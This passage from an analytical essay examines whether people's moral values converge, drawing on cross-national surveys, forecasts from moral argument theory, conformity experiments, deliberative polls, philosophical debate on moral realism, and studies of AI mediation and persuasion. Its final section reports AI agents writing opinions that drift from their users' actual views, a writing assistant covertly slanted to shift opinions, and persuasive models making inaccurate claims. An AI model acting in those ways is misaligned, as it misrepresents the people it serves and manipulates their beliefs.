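| Obedience is important in children: Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 → 31 points |
| Divorce is justifiable: Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35 → 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable: Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20 → 0.30 |
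| Responsibility is important in children: Canada, Hong Kong | 53%, 19% | 47%, 52% | 34 → 5 points |

Obedience was the only topic on which people in the two countries moved in opposite directions and the gap grew. On divorce and homosexuality, they moved in the same direction at different speeds. On responsibility, Canada and Hong Kong ended up much closer together, although Jackson and Medvedev present this pair as an example of divergence.

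The long-run figures are hard to interpret because the set of countries in the survey changed. When Jackson and Medvedev compared countries with one another, they had usable data for 11 countries in the first round and 52 in the last. Adding more varied countries would increase the spread even if nobody changed their mind, so the 141% figure may exaggerate the real change.

Among the 33 countries that took part in all three decades (the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s), the average distance between a country and the world's midpoint was about 0.01 higher in the 2000s than in the 1990s, on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not rise further in the 2010s. Countries seem to have moved apart, but not by much across all 40 questions, and the divergence has slowed.

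### Wealth, region and access to information

Richer countries differ more in their values from the rest of the world than poorer ones do, even after allowing for inequality, political rights, globalization and distance from the equator. Within Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but in Asia and Africa wealth and distinctiveness were not significantly related. Income per person doubled from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong over the same two decades, but opinion on homosexuality changed more in Canada.

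Neighbouring countries have become more similar in their values relative to distant ones. The standardized link between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.13 in the third round, which covered 48 countries in this comparison, to 0.35 in the seventh. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that values have converged within regions. The figures alone don't establish this, because the link would also grow stronger if neighbours drifted apart more slowly than other countries.

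They found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which grew in some and shrank in others. The results give little support to the idea that education and mass media brought people's values closer together over these four decades, either within countries or between them. But people didn't all receive the same information. Some governments restrict foreign media, and audiences often prefer national or regional programmes. A Pakistani and an Australian may both know far more than their grandparents did but have learned quite different things. The growing gap between their countries on divorce could therefore partly reflect different beliefs about how it affects children.

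### Predicting which moral opinions will spread

Moral argument theory, developed by a group of researchers in Sweden, seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to this theory, almost everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness, but only moral conservatives also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. An opinion supported by good arguments about harm and fairness can win converts among both moral conservatives and others, so it should gradually become more popular.

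Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson tested the theory in 2019 on 74 issues, using 44 years of American polls, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Opinions had spread faster when harm and fairness arguments supported them more strongly. Nautilus reports that the researchers used this finding to explain why support for gay rights, gender equality and racial equality has grown faster than support for abortion rights or affirmative action, where such arguments are less one-sided.

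To measure how well arguments support an opinion, the researchers show people a list of general arguments, such as that someone is being denied their rights. People tick the ones that could justify their own view, then the ones that could justify the opposite view. If 60% tick an argument in favour of an opinion and 10% tick it against, the difference is 0.5. The opinion's argument advantage is the average difference over the harm and fairness arguments, and in later studies liberty arguments too. It can range from −1 to 1.

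People who disagree about an issue largely agree on these ratings, which is another form of meta-consensus. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* compared people of different ages, education levels and politics, and compared the United States with Britain, Israel and Brazil.

A theory that fits past trends may still predict future ones badly. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, registered forecasts for 102 opinions before the next General Social Survey results came out. The new survey included 60 of them, and the forecasts got the direction of change right for 68%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The forecasts explained 13% of the variation in how much opinions changed. Their typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast that nothing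 would change. Extending past trends did just as well as the theory's forecasts.

The researchers then left out 14 questions connected with the protests after George Floyd's murder or the attack on the US Capitol. Without these, the forecasts got the direction of change right for 76% of questions and explained 39% of the variation. This was a reasonable check, but they grouped the questions after seeing the results. The pandemic had also forced the survey to move from interviews to online questionnaires, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%, so some of the apparent changes in opinion may reflect changes in who answered.

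The forecasts should do better over longer periods, when one-off events matter less. When the researchers applied the method to 2010 to 2018, the typical error was 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for a prediction of no change. However, they collected their ratings of the arguments after 2010, so this was not a forecast in the usual sense.

### A test in 94 societies

In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. They measured change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of people who hold an opinion to people who don't. An increase of 0.64 per decade means this ratio nearly doubles every ten years.

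| | Argument advantage | Change in log odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Lying can be justified | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 |

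Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.63, so the measure accounts for about 40% of the variation. The researchers acknowledge that the theory clearly fails on immigrants' rights. They suggest that people became more worried about the economic and social effects of immigration as the number of migrants grew, which would be a change in factual beliefs. The theory also fails on beating children, which became slightly more acceptable in the 35 countries with data, although harm arguments clearly count against the practice. Opinion moved against the argument advantage on 11 of the 33 issues, though the advantage was small on most of these.

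The correlation doesn't show that arguments caused the changes. Several questions overlap. Two concern homosexuality, three concern abortion and others concern sex or marriage, so declining religious belief could have made people more permissive on many of them at once, whatever arguments they heard. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity predict change about as well as arguments from harm and fairness do, but in the opposite direction (−0.65). The data are therefore equally consistent with harm and fairness arguments persuading people and with appeals to authority and purity becoming less persuasive.

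People in Greece and the United States rated the arguments, answering in English. Their ratings agreed closely, but people elsewhere might see the arguments differently. For example, a parent who thinks strict obedience keeps children safe would count it as a form of care.

### How opinions can move the same way while countries move apart

The findings of Jackson and Medvedev and of the Swedish group can both be right. Suppose 20% of people in one country and 5% in another accept some practice, and in both countries the ratio of people who accept it to people who reject it is multiplied by 1.9 every decade.

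| Years | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 20 | 47% | 16% | 31 points |
| 40 | 77% | 41% | 36 points |
| 60 | 92% | 71% | 21 points |
| 80 | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

The gap between the two countries widens for forty years, even though opinion in both is moving in the same direction at the same rate in log odds. The gap then closes because fewer people in the first country remain to be persuaded. A researcher would report divergence with four decades of data and convergence with eight.

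In the 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues also found, as they had predicted, that opinions with an argument advantage spread faster in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness than on the other moral foundations. This difference in speed would widen the gaps between countries and make them last longer.

It is unclear whether the slower countries will catch up. Divergence has slowed since the 2000s, which could mean that they have begun to catch up or that countries have settled into lasting differences. The flat averages in Asia and Africa and Pakistanis' growing emphasis on obedience are evidence against a simple delay. The Swedish group repeatedly split the societies it studied into two random halves and found that opinion in each half had changed in similar ways, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.95. This is evidence for a common direction, but it doesn't settle whether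 the slower countries will catch up, because averages over that many societies can agree even if opinion in several of them is moving the other way.

### Agreement without a change in values

The theory also describes how disagreement within a country could grow and then shrink. In the researchers' computer model, every person is either a moral liberal or a moral conservative and stays that way. If half of each group initially holds an opinion with an argument advantage, liberals move towards it first and a gap opens. Conservatives find the arguments on both sides equally persuasive, but they hear the case for the opinion more often as more liberals adopt it, and they begin to follow. If the process runs long enough, everyone ends up holding the opinion, though nobody has changed which kinds of moral concern they respond to.

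Some direct evidence supports the model's main assumption. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could sway both liberals and conservatives, whereas arguments about authority, loyalty and purity worked on conservatives. Strimling says in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* that this tilts public debate towards liberal positions.

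So far, though, the opinions of people who talk more about politics fit the early stage of the model rather than the late one. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) used two large American surveys to compare people who discuss politics often with those who rarely do. Liberals who discussed politics often held more liberal moral opinions than other liberals, while conservatives' opinions varied little with how often they discussed it. As a result, the most talkative liberals and conservatives were further apart than the least talkative. The same pattern could also arise if strong opinions make people more talkative.

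Even if conservatives eventually follow, polls alone can't show why. In the model, they change their minds because they hear one side's arguments more often. But the trend would look much the same if people were just adopting whatever opinion was becoming common around them.

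## Telling persuasion by reasons from conformity

Someone who accepts an argument and someone who goes along with the people around her may give the same answer on a questionnaire. The difference matters for the claim that informed people come to agree, because conformity doesn't show what people think after weighing the arguments.

Suppose six of the twelve members of a citizens' jury oppose a carbon tax at first, but all twelve support it by the end. The opponents may have learned that a rebate would protect poor families and decided that this met their objection. They may have grown tired of disagreeing with the others. Or the briefing paper may have left out most of the evidence against the tax.

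An organizer who has ruled out social pressure still has to rule out slant, because a slanted paper can bring people together even if they all reason well. Imagine ten equally strong studies of whether the tax would cut emissions, five finding that it would and five that it wouldn't. Each favourable study doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them, so someone who read all ten would end up where she started. A paper that describes four favourable studies and one unfavourable one multiplies the odds by 8. A doubter would go from a probability of 0.2 to 0.67 and a believer from 0.8 to 0.97, which halves the gap between them.

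### Asch's experiments

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments that isolated social pressure by giving people no reasons. Groups of seven to nine male students compared the lengths of lines and called out their answers in turn. All but one student in each group were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds those working for him all gave the same wrong answer. People judging the lines in ordinary conditions make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a united majority gave its wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

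In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had quickly concluded that the others were right. Others hadn't wanted to spoil the results, or thought their disagreement with the majority revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Some who held out had come to believe the majority was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw.

In Asch's conformity experiments, a single opponent had almost no effect on people's answers. With two opponents, people answered wrongly 13.6% of the time, and with three, 31.8%, but adding more made little difference. One ally who answered correctly cut errors to about a quarter of the usual rate. Even someone who disagreed with everyone and was further from the truth than the majority reduced errors to 9%. Groups in a deliberative poll should therefore produce less pressure to conform than Asch's did, because random assignment seldom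 leaves anyone alone with their opinion.

Political questions usually have less clear answers than questions about the length of a line. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line-length experiment in Bern, with usable data from 202 participants, and then asked them five questions about Swiss politics. When the group was wrong about the lines, 33% of participants' answers were wrong, or 25% when they earned a franc for each correct answer. On politics, 72% of participants said trade unions should have more power if everyone else had said so, compared with 29% if everyone else had said no. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

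Nobody in the group had offered an argument, so reasons can't explain the difference. But participants gave their answers aloud and no private retest is reported, so we can't tell how many would have given the same answers alone the next day.

### Wanting to fit in and trusting other people's judgment

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence that Asch's experiments had mixed together. Normative influence leads people to meet others' expectations, for example to avoid ridicule. Informational influence leads them to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Someone who thinks "seven people with good eyesight can't all be wrong" is responding to informational influence. That may be sensible, but it doesn't involve examining an argument for the conclusion.

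In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard reported a version of Asch's line experiment with 101 students. Some sat face to face with the experimenters' accomplices. The rest sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and saw lights that supposedly showed three other people's choices. The table gives the students' average number of errors on the 24 rounds in which the other people's answers were wrong.

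| | Errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, with theatre tickets for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Behind partitions, after writing down one's own answer | 1.37 |

Hiding people from one another reduced errors only modestly. Informational influence probably caused some of the remaining errors, though Deutsch and Gerard acknowledge that many students didn't realise their answers were anonymous. The offer of tickets should have made people more careful, but errors doubled. Seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others. Members of citizens' assemblies also share a task, so they may come to feel the same obligation and conform because of it.

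Writing down an answer first nearly eliminated the errors. Participants in a deliberative poll do something similar when they fill in the first questionnaire, but they may do so weeks before deliberating and never look at their answers again.

Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, tried to separate the effect of information from that of social pressure in a real political dispute. They asked students at Penn State whether the university should have fired its football coach, Joe Paterno, after an assistant's child abuse came to light. In the control group, 24 students read about the case and arguments against their own opinion, and 8% changed their minds. Another 34 read the same information, then spent at least half an hour with two to four of the researchers' accomplices, who all argued against them. In a secret ballot afterwards,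 38% had changed their minds.

Conformity may not explain the whole 30-point difference. Some students may have heard better reasons, because a person in the room, unlike a sheet of paper, can answer an objection. The study was also small, and 16 of its participants came from a pilot without random assignment. Without them, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also compared the secret ballot with what students had said during the discussion. A tenth changed their position aloud but not on the ballot, and another tenth did the reverse. A third changed both. (These shares imply that 43% changed on the ballot, which doesn't match the 38% reported elsewhere in the paper.) One student told the experimenter that he agreed with the group but had refused to admit it to them. A secret ballot identifies people who only pretended to agree, but it can't show why the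 others changed their minds.

### When one person can persuade a group

The American psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that how a group settles on an answer depends largely on whether someone who knows the answer can demonstrate it to the rest. In a 1986 paper with Alan Ellis, he set out what this requires. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. The member with the right answer must be able and willing to explain it, and the others must know enough to recognise that it is right.

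When a problem meets these conditions, a group usually adopts the correct answer even if only one member starts with it. On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, that member often needs one supporter. On matters of judgment, such as whether a painting is beautiful or a defendant deserves leniency, the group usually adopts the view of the initial majority.

If 30% of people can solve a problem, a randomly chosen group of five has an 83% chance of including at least one person who can solve it, a 47% chance of including at least two, and a 16% chance of including a majority. Researchers can compare these figures with how often real groups succeed to infer whether a group needs one such member, two, or a majority to reach the right answer.

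Most questions about values are matters of judgment. No calculation that everyone accepts will prove, for example, that privacy should count twice as much as convenience. But people can sometimes demonstrate that a moral view rests on a factual mistake, or that it contradicts another view the same person holds. A lone member who demonstrates this could win over a group, at least on that part of the question.

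If majorities win on questions of value, discussion may produce complete agreement within groups but only slightly reduce disagreement across society. Suppose 60% of people hold one view and 40% the opposite, and we divide them at random into groups of five that each adopt their majority's view. About 68% of the groups will end up unanimously holding the majority view and 32% the minority view. The chance that two people picked at random from the whole population disagree will fall only from 48% to 43%.

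A majority may win without exerting pressure, because more people can think of more arguments. In a 1987 study, Martin Kaplan and Charles Miller examined what mock jurors said to each other. When juries had to set compensation for a loss, a mostly factual matter, members mainly exchanged facts and arguments. When they had to decide how much to punish the defendant, they appealed more to what others wanted or to the need to agree, especially if the verdict had to be unanimous. So pressure to agree may be strongest on the questions that depend most on values.

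### A prediction about 21 deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues used the small groups in 21 deliberative polls to test whether this sort of pressure drives opinion change. They put each policy attitude on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three effects on a group:

- homogenization, a fall in the standard deviation of its members' attitudes (the square root of the variance)
- polarization, a move in its average attitude towards whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start
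- domination, a move in its average towards the initial average of its male, better-educated or richer members.

If group members mainly seek approval and avoid disagreement, their views should become more alike and move further in the direction the group already leaned. If less privileged members speak less confidently, or others pay them less attention, the group should also move towards the views of its privileged members. Luskin and colleagues therefore predicted that social pressure would produce all three effects strongly and most of the time.

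They expected no such regular pattern when people weigh the merits. Some people hold views that are too extreme because they hear mostly from their own side, and good discussion should moderate those views. Others have hardly thought about the subject and sit near the midpoint, so good discussion should help them take a side. If these two tendencies are about equally strong, each should occur in about half of all cases.

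The data cover 139 policy issues and 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed only some of the issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

| | Share of pairs | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | 0.022 away from the nearer end |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.008 towards men |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | 0.013 away from them |
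| Domination by people with higher incomes | 48.5% | Almost none |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | 46.6% | 0.015 away from them |

Participants' answers moved by 0.203 on average and group averages by 0.092, though some of this movement will be survey error. Luskin and colleagues conclude that the discussions mostly involved people weighing the merits.

To show how small the homogenization is, Luskin and colleagues describe a group of 20 whose standard deviation is 0.245. If just two members move 0.1 closer to the average, the standard deviation falls by 0.015, slightly more than the average fall of 0.013 in the polls. The effect looks less trivial as a change in variance, because a fall of 0.013 from 0.245 would reduce the variance by about 10%. But Goyal and colleagues found that variance typically falls by 6–7% among people who only answer the same questions twice. Because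 Luskin and colleagues make no such comparison, much of the homogenization they found may have nothing to do with discussion.

### What averages near zero can hide

Social pressure and learning could both be strong and still leave the spread of opinion almost unchanged. Suppose two members of a group of ten start at 0, two at 1, and six at 0.5 because they have no real opinion. The four with extreme views move 0.2 towards the middle to avoid seeming unreasonable. The other six learn enough to take sides, three moving to 0.2 and three to 0.8. The standard deviation falls from 0.316 to 0.300, close to the average fall in the 21 polls, although everyone has moved by at least 0.2.

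Groups whose members became more alike also tended to move towards an extreme, with a correlation of 0.358. That could mean social pressure affected some groups but not others. But the scale may account for part of the correlation, because ratings have less room to spread out near its ends. The largest possible standard deviation falls from 0.5 when the average is 0.5 to 0.3 when the average is 0.9.

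Slanted briefing papers would also go undetected. Suppose the papers push every group up by 0.09. A group that starts at 0.6 will polarize, and one that starts at 0.4 will moderate. If equal numbers start on each side, half the pairs will show polarization, average polarization will be zero, and the groups' averages will move about as much as Luskin and colleagues found. Their results are good evidence against strong, general pressure towards each group's own majority, but they can't show whether the materials were fair.

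The prediction is also doubtful if good reasoning does bring people together. If a group weighed the merits well and found that one side had a much better case, its members' attitudes would become far more alike. Luskin and colleagues suggest that strong homogenization could be a sign of poor deliberation, but it could instead be a sign of good deliberation. Their interpretation assumes that people's attitudes start out too far apart about as often as they start out too close together, and nobody can check this without knowing the full-consideration attitudes.

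Other researchers have looked at why particular individuals change their opinions. Two studies used Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll that brought 348 people from across the European Union to Brussels to discuss immigration and climate change. David Sanders (2012) found clear changes in opinion, but the five mechanisms he tested explained little about who changed. Marlène Gerber and colleagues (2014) analysed the discussions of immigration. They concluded that well-justified arguments accounted for part of the change and found little sign of harmful group pressure. Sean Westwood (2015) also linked individuals' opinion changes to well-justified arguments from other participants.

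These findings are compatible, since arguments can have an effect and still leave most of the variation unexplained. They don't establish whether people were persuaded by reasons or conformed, because a speaker who gives reasons may also be confident and well liked. An experiment could separate the effect of the argument from that of the speaker by having the same person present a strong argument to some groups and a weak one to others.

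### Practical tests

Someone assessing a claim of convergence can look for several signs that conformity wasn't the cause. Each can mislead.

| Sign | Why it counts against conformity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People give their new opinion anonymously | They have nothing to gain from pretending | They may have trusted the majority without weighing its reasons |
| The change lasts for weeks | The group is no longer there to disapprove | Conformity can last, and people forget good arguments |
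| Groups with opposite starting majorities end up on the same side | Conformity would have kept them apart | They may have read the same slanted papers |
| People who learned the most changed the most | Learning seems to have caused the change | They may have learned one-sided facts, or been more attentive to everything, including the mood of the room |
| People changed their order on the scale | Simple conformity draws everyone in and keeps their order | Survey error also changes the order |

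A lasting change of view is weaker evidence of persuasion by reasons than it seems. *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from a social psychology textbook, explains that informational influence, in which people conform because they think others are right, normally produces real and lasting changes in belief. Mallinson and Hatemi cite a study by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes changed after they met a group that unanimously disagreed with them, and the change persisted even though the group had discussed nothing. A return to old views, as in America in One Room, also doesn't prove that people had only been conforming.

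Comparing groups that started on opposite sides is more informative, and organizers can do it with data they already have. If they assigned people at random, some groups will have started with a majority in favour of a proposal and others with a majority against. In the Finnish experiment, opponents of immigration became more tolerant in groups made up entirely of opponents. Wanting to fit in can't easily explain that, but the balanced information might, or perhaps a wish to please the organizers.

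Passing several tests is better than passing one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we start with even odds on whether reasons or conformity brought a group together. We judge that lasting change is twice as likely if the cause was reasons, and that groups with opposite majorities are five times as likely to end up on the same side. If we observe both, Bayes' rule gives:

1 × 2 × 5 = 10

The odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of reasons, a probability of about 91%. Multiplying this way is correct only if the two results are independent once we know the cause. If groups that agree across the board always keep their new views, whatever caused the agreement, then persistence adds no evidence and the odds are only 5 to 1.

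The calculation also left out the possibility that the materials were slanted. Suppose a fair exchange of reasons, conformity and slanted materials start out equally likely, and that slanted materials would produce both results as often as a fair exchange of reasons would. The odds become 10 to 1 to 10, and the probability that people agreed because of a fair exchange of reasons is only 48%. The two tests nearly rule out conformity but don't distinguish fair materials from slanted ones, which would require organizers to vary the materials.

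### Whether agreement would point to moral truth

Even if people pass every test and have come to share a value because of the reasons they heard, they may not have discovered a moral truth. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that this depends on what explains their agreement. When scientists converge on a theory, the best explanation may be that the theory describes how things are, and that the facts guided their research towards it. Williams thought people might converge in ethics too, but with a different explanation, such as that they have similar needs and have to live together.

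Agreement can rest on excellent reasons without reflecting any independent truth. All the drivers in a country have good reason to keep to the same side of the road, but neither side was correct before they settled on it. Members of a discussion group also don't form their views independently. If a hundred people agree after reading the same papers and listening to one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

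Michael Huemer, an American philosopher, thinks history supports moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In a 2016 paper he pointed to the abolition of slavery, the decline of torture and the spread of democracy and women's rights. Over a few centuries, many societies with different traditions have moved towards liberal values, by which he means respect for the equality and dignity of individuals and opposition to needless violence. He argued that this shift was too fast for genetic evolution to explain and too consistent to be chance. In his view, it happened because some people see their society's moral errors more clearly than others do and gradually persuade the rest.

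Jeroen Hopster replied in 2020 that we can explain the same history without moral truths. Societies have developed similar economies and technologies, learned from disasters, and faced similar problems of cooperation. People also notice inconsistencies in their own views, such as demanding rights for themselves that they deny to others. The survey evidence also complicates Huemer's account, since opinion on divorce and homosexuality has stayed about the same in much of Asia and Africa while becoming more liberal elsewhere.

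The Swedish finding is that opinions supported by arguments about harm and fairness tend to spread. Huemer could say that people respond to such arguments because harm and unfairness really are wrong. But the other side also claims to predict this trend, so the finding does little to decide between the two.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that some moral disagreements would probably survive even under ideal conditions for discussion. This would be a problem for realists who expect ideal reasoners to agree, as Michael Smith did in 1994. One of their main examples is the "culture of honor" that Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen described in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight after the man boasted of an affair with his fiancée. Employers in the South and West responded more sympathetically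 than those in the North. There was no such difference when the applicant had instead stolen a car.

Doris and Plakias doubted that bias, faulty reasoning or different factual beliefs could explain this disagreement. But a person who thinks that ignoring an insult invites a worse attack has a factual reason to fight, which someone who relies on the police may not share. The employers also had not discussed the question with one another, so their answers are only indirect evidence of what they would think after doing so.

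Realists can also deny that moral truth requires agreement, since many people may be unable to recognise some truths, however carefully they think. This protects realism from the argument about honour, but it also weakens any argument from convergence. A philosopher who says that disagreement among careful people doesn't count against moral truth needs to explain why agreement among them should count in its favour.

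Doris and Plakias allow that moral realism may be true of some questions and not others. Careful people might all reject slavery because they can discover a moral truth about it, yet still disagree indefinitely about when an insult justifies violence. On that view, agreement about slavery would give us little reason to expect agreement about how high an income floor should be.

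## Judging what AI information and mediation change

AI systems can now do some of the work of the organizers, experts and fellow participants in a deliberative event. They can mediate between people who disagree, supply facts and arguments, and give moral advice. Researchers have tested all these uses, but they have mostly asked participants about policies, so changes in beliefs rather than values could explain many of the results.

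### How an AI mediator works

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, writes statements that a group of people might all accept. The people never talk to one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five, who took these steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
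2. A language model, a program that generates text, writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model predicts from each person's opinion how he or she would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the group the statements that do best.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
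6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements. The participants rank those too, then choose between the best revised statement and the earlier winner.

The researchers ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. In one, a member of each group competed with the AI as a mediator, and was given some training and promised a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and the AI ran on Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best mediators of either kind today.

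The researchers measured how divided each group was by subtracting the smaller side's percentage of the group from the larger side's. A group with three people in favour and two against scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so one person in every 25 switching would produce the same average rise.

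This score records which side people are on, but not how far apart they are. It can rise from 20 to 100 if a whole group moves up the scale together, even though their ratings stay as spread out as before.

A comparison group of 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their score did not change. They also answered the same questions twice, so repeating the survey probably doesn't explain the rise in the mediated groups. But the researchers recruited this group separately, so its members may have differed in other ways. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a similar rise when the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests the benefit comes from mediation rather than AI.

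### Whether people who endorse a statement have changed their minds

Participants reported no change of view after 60% of the discussions. After 67%, they said the group's final statement expressed their view better than their own original opinion did. These figures add up to 127%, so in at least a quarter of cases people must have preferred the group's statement while reporting no change of view. The statement may have put their opinion more clearly, or added a qualification they already accepted. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may also endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly. Members of the French convention could have approved its report for the same reason.

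Some participants changed sides, and conformity is one possible reason. They wrote in private, so they didn't have to disagree with anyone face to face, but they could largely tell what the others thought from the group's statement. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. The researchers found no link between how many of the statements leaned towards the majority and how far people moved towards it. That counts against conformity, though people may be able to tell which way the group leans from a single statement.

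The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to resemble the British population discussed nine questions in small groups. Opinion shifted on five of the questions. The last column is calculated with the formula for the chance that two people disagree, with everyone counted as either agreeing with the proposal or not.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after | Chance that two people disagree |
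|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | 48% → 38% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | 48% → 50% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | 49% → 49% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | 35% → 26% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | 38% → 32% |

On asylum and national pride, the members' views shifted in the same direction, but the members remained as divided as before. Their views on Brexit didn't change. The evidence for the last three shifts in the table is weaker than the evidence for the shifts on prisons and asylum.

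The assembly heard no experts, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If several members share a false belief, the system may include it in a statement that everyone then reads.

### Later mediators and AI delegates

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) define more carefully what the system looks for, though they report no new experiment. They define common ground as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them. A group can therefore find common ground while everyone's values stay the same. They suggest that an AI mediator could also list what a group agrees on and what it still disputes, which would help the group reach a meta-consensus.

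One proposal for mediating among a thousand people would find common ground within 100 tables of ten, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. But a statement written to win approval from so many people may be too bland to be useful, and people may learn to misstate their opinions to influence the result.

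Machine mediation also leaves out personal contact. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, praises the 2024 results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. The voters in Dallas felt warmer towards their opponents after spending a weekend with them, which users of the Habermas Machine cannot do.

AI could instead teach people to find common ground themselves. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A language model predicted how much support each draft would get from 90 people whom an AI system had interviewed. The students who could also hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their views reported understanding other perspectives better, and their drafts acknowledged more of those perspectives. They were learning to accommodate other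 people's values, which is different from coming to share them.

Habermolt, a public website, goes further by letting AI agents deliberate while their users are away (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions on the user's behalf. The agents also propose and rank statements for the whole group. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

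Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with identical texts scoring 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the score reflects wording as well as position. But the difference suggests that language models may be replacing users' views with the models' own typical answers. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. A survey of the agents might therefore show convergence that hadn't happened among the people they represent.

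AI can also influence people who do their own writing. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers set up to favour one side. Their texts and their answers to a later survey both leaned towards that side. If millions of people used an assistant with the same slant, their opinions could converge without anyone weighing the arguments.

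Writing styles can converge too. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha reported in 2025 that AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like that of Americans. Researchers who measure agreement by comparing texts could easily mistake similar style for shared values.

### How far AI can move political attitudes

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. On average, agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group, and 15.2 points higher among people who had disagreed at first. Conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, retained between 36% and 42% of their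 effect after a month.

The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. Moral reframing, the technique that Feinberg and Willer used on environmental messages, worked less well than telling a model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

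These results are limited evidence that facts can settle disputes, because many of the models' claims were inaccurate. About 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but for one version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims.

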